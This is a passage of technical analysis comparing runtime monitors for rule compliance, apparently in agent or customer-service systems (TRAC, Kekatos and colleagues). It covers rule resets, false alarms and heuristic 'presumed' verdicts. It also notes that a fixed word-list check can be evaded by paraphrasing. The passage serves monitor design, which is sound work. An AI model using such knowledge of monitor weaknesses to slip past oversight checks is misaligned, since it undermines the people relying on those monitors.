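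TRAC limits the effect of labelling errors by resetting a rule after each definite verdict, so one mistake doesn't leave the rule permanently violated. But a reset can erase history that the rule needs. If the identity check is a single event, Rule A becomes permanently satisfied when the customer passes. The reset then restores the original rule, so TRAC treats the next refund as unverified and raises a false alarm. Labelling the customer as "verified" at every later step would avoid this. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* also warns against routine resets because they can erase approvals and revocations.

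Kekatos and colleagues instead mark verdicts that rest on a heuristic as "presumably" satisfied or violated. The company can then send presumed violations to a person and block only definite ones. Their text check is a fixed list of words, so these verdicts come with no error rate, and an attacker could avoid the check by paraphrasing. Their rules also include no obligations. With an obligation such as the complaint rule, a completion gate would have to handle two uncertainties, whether the offer might still come and whether the message was really a complaint. The gate would have to record them separately, since waiting can resolve only the first, and someone has to reread the message to resolve the second.
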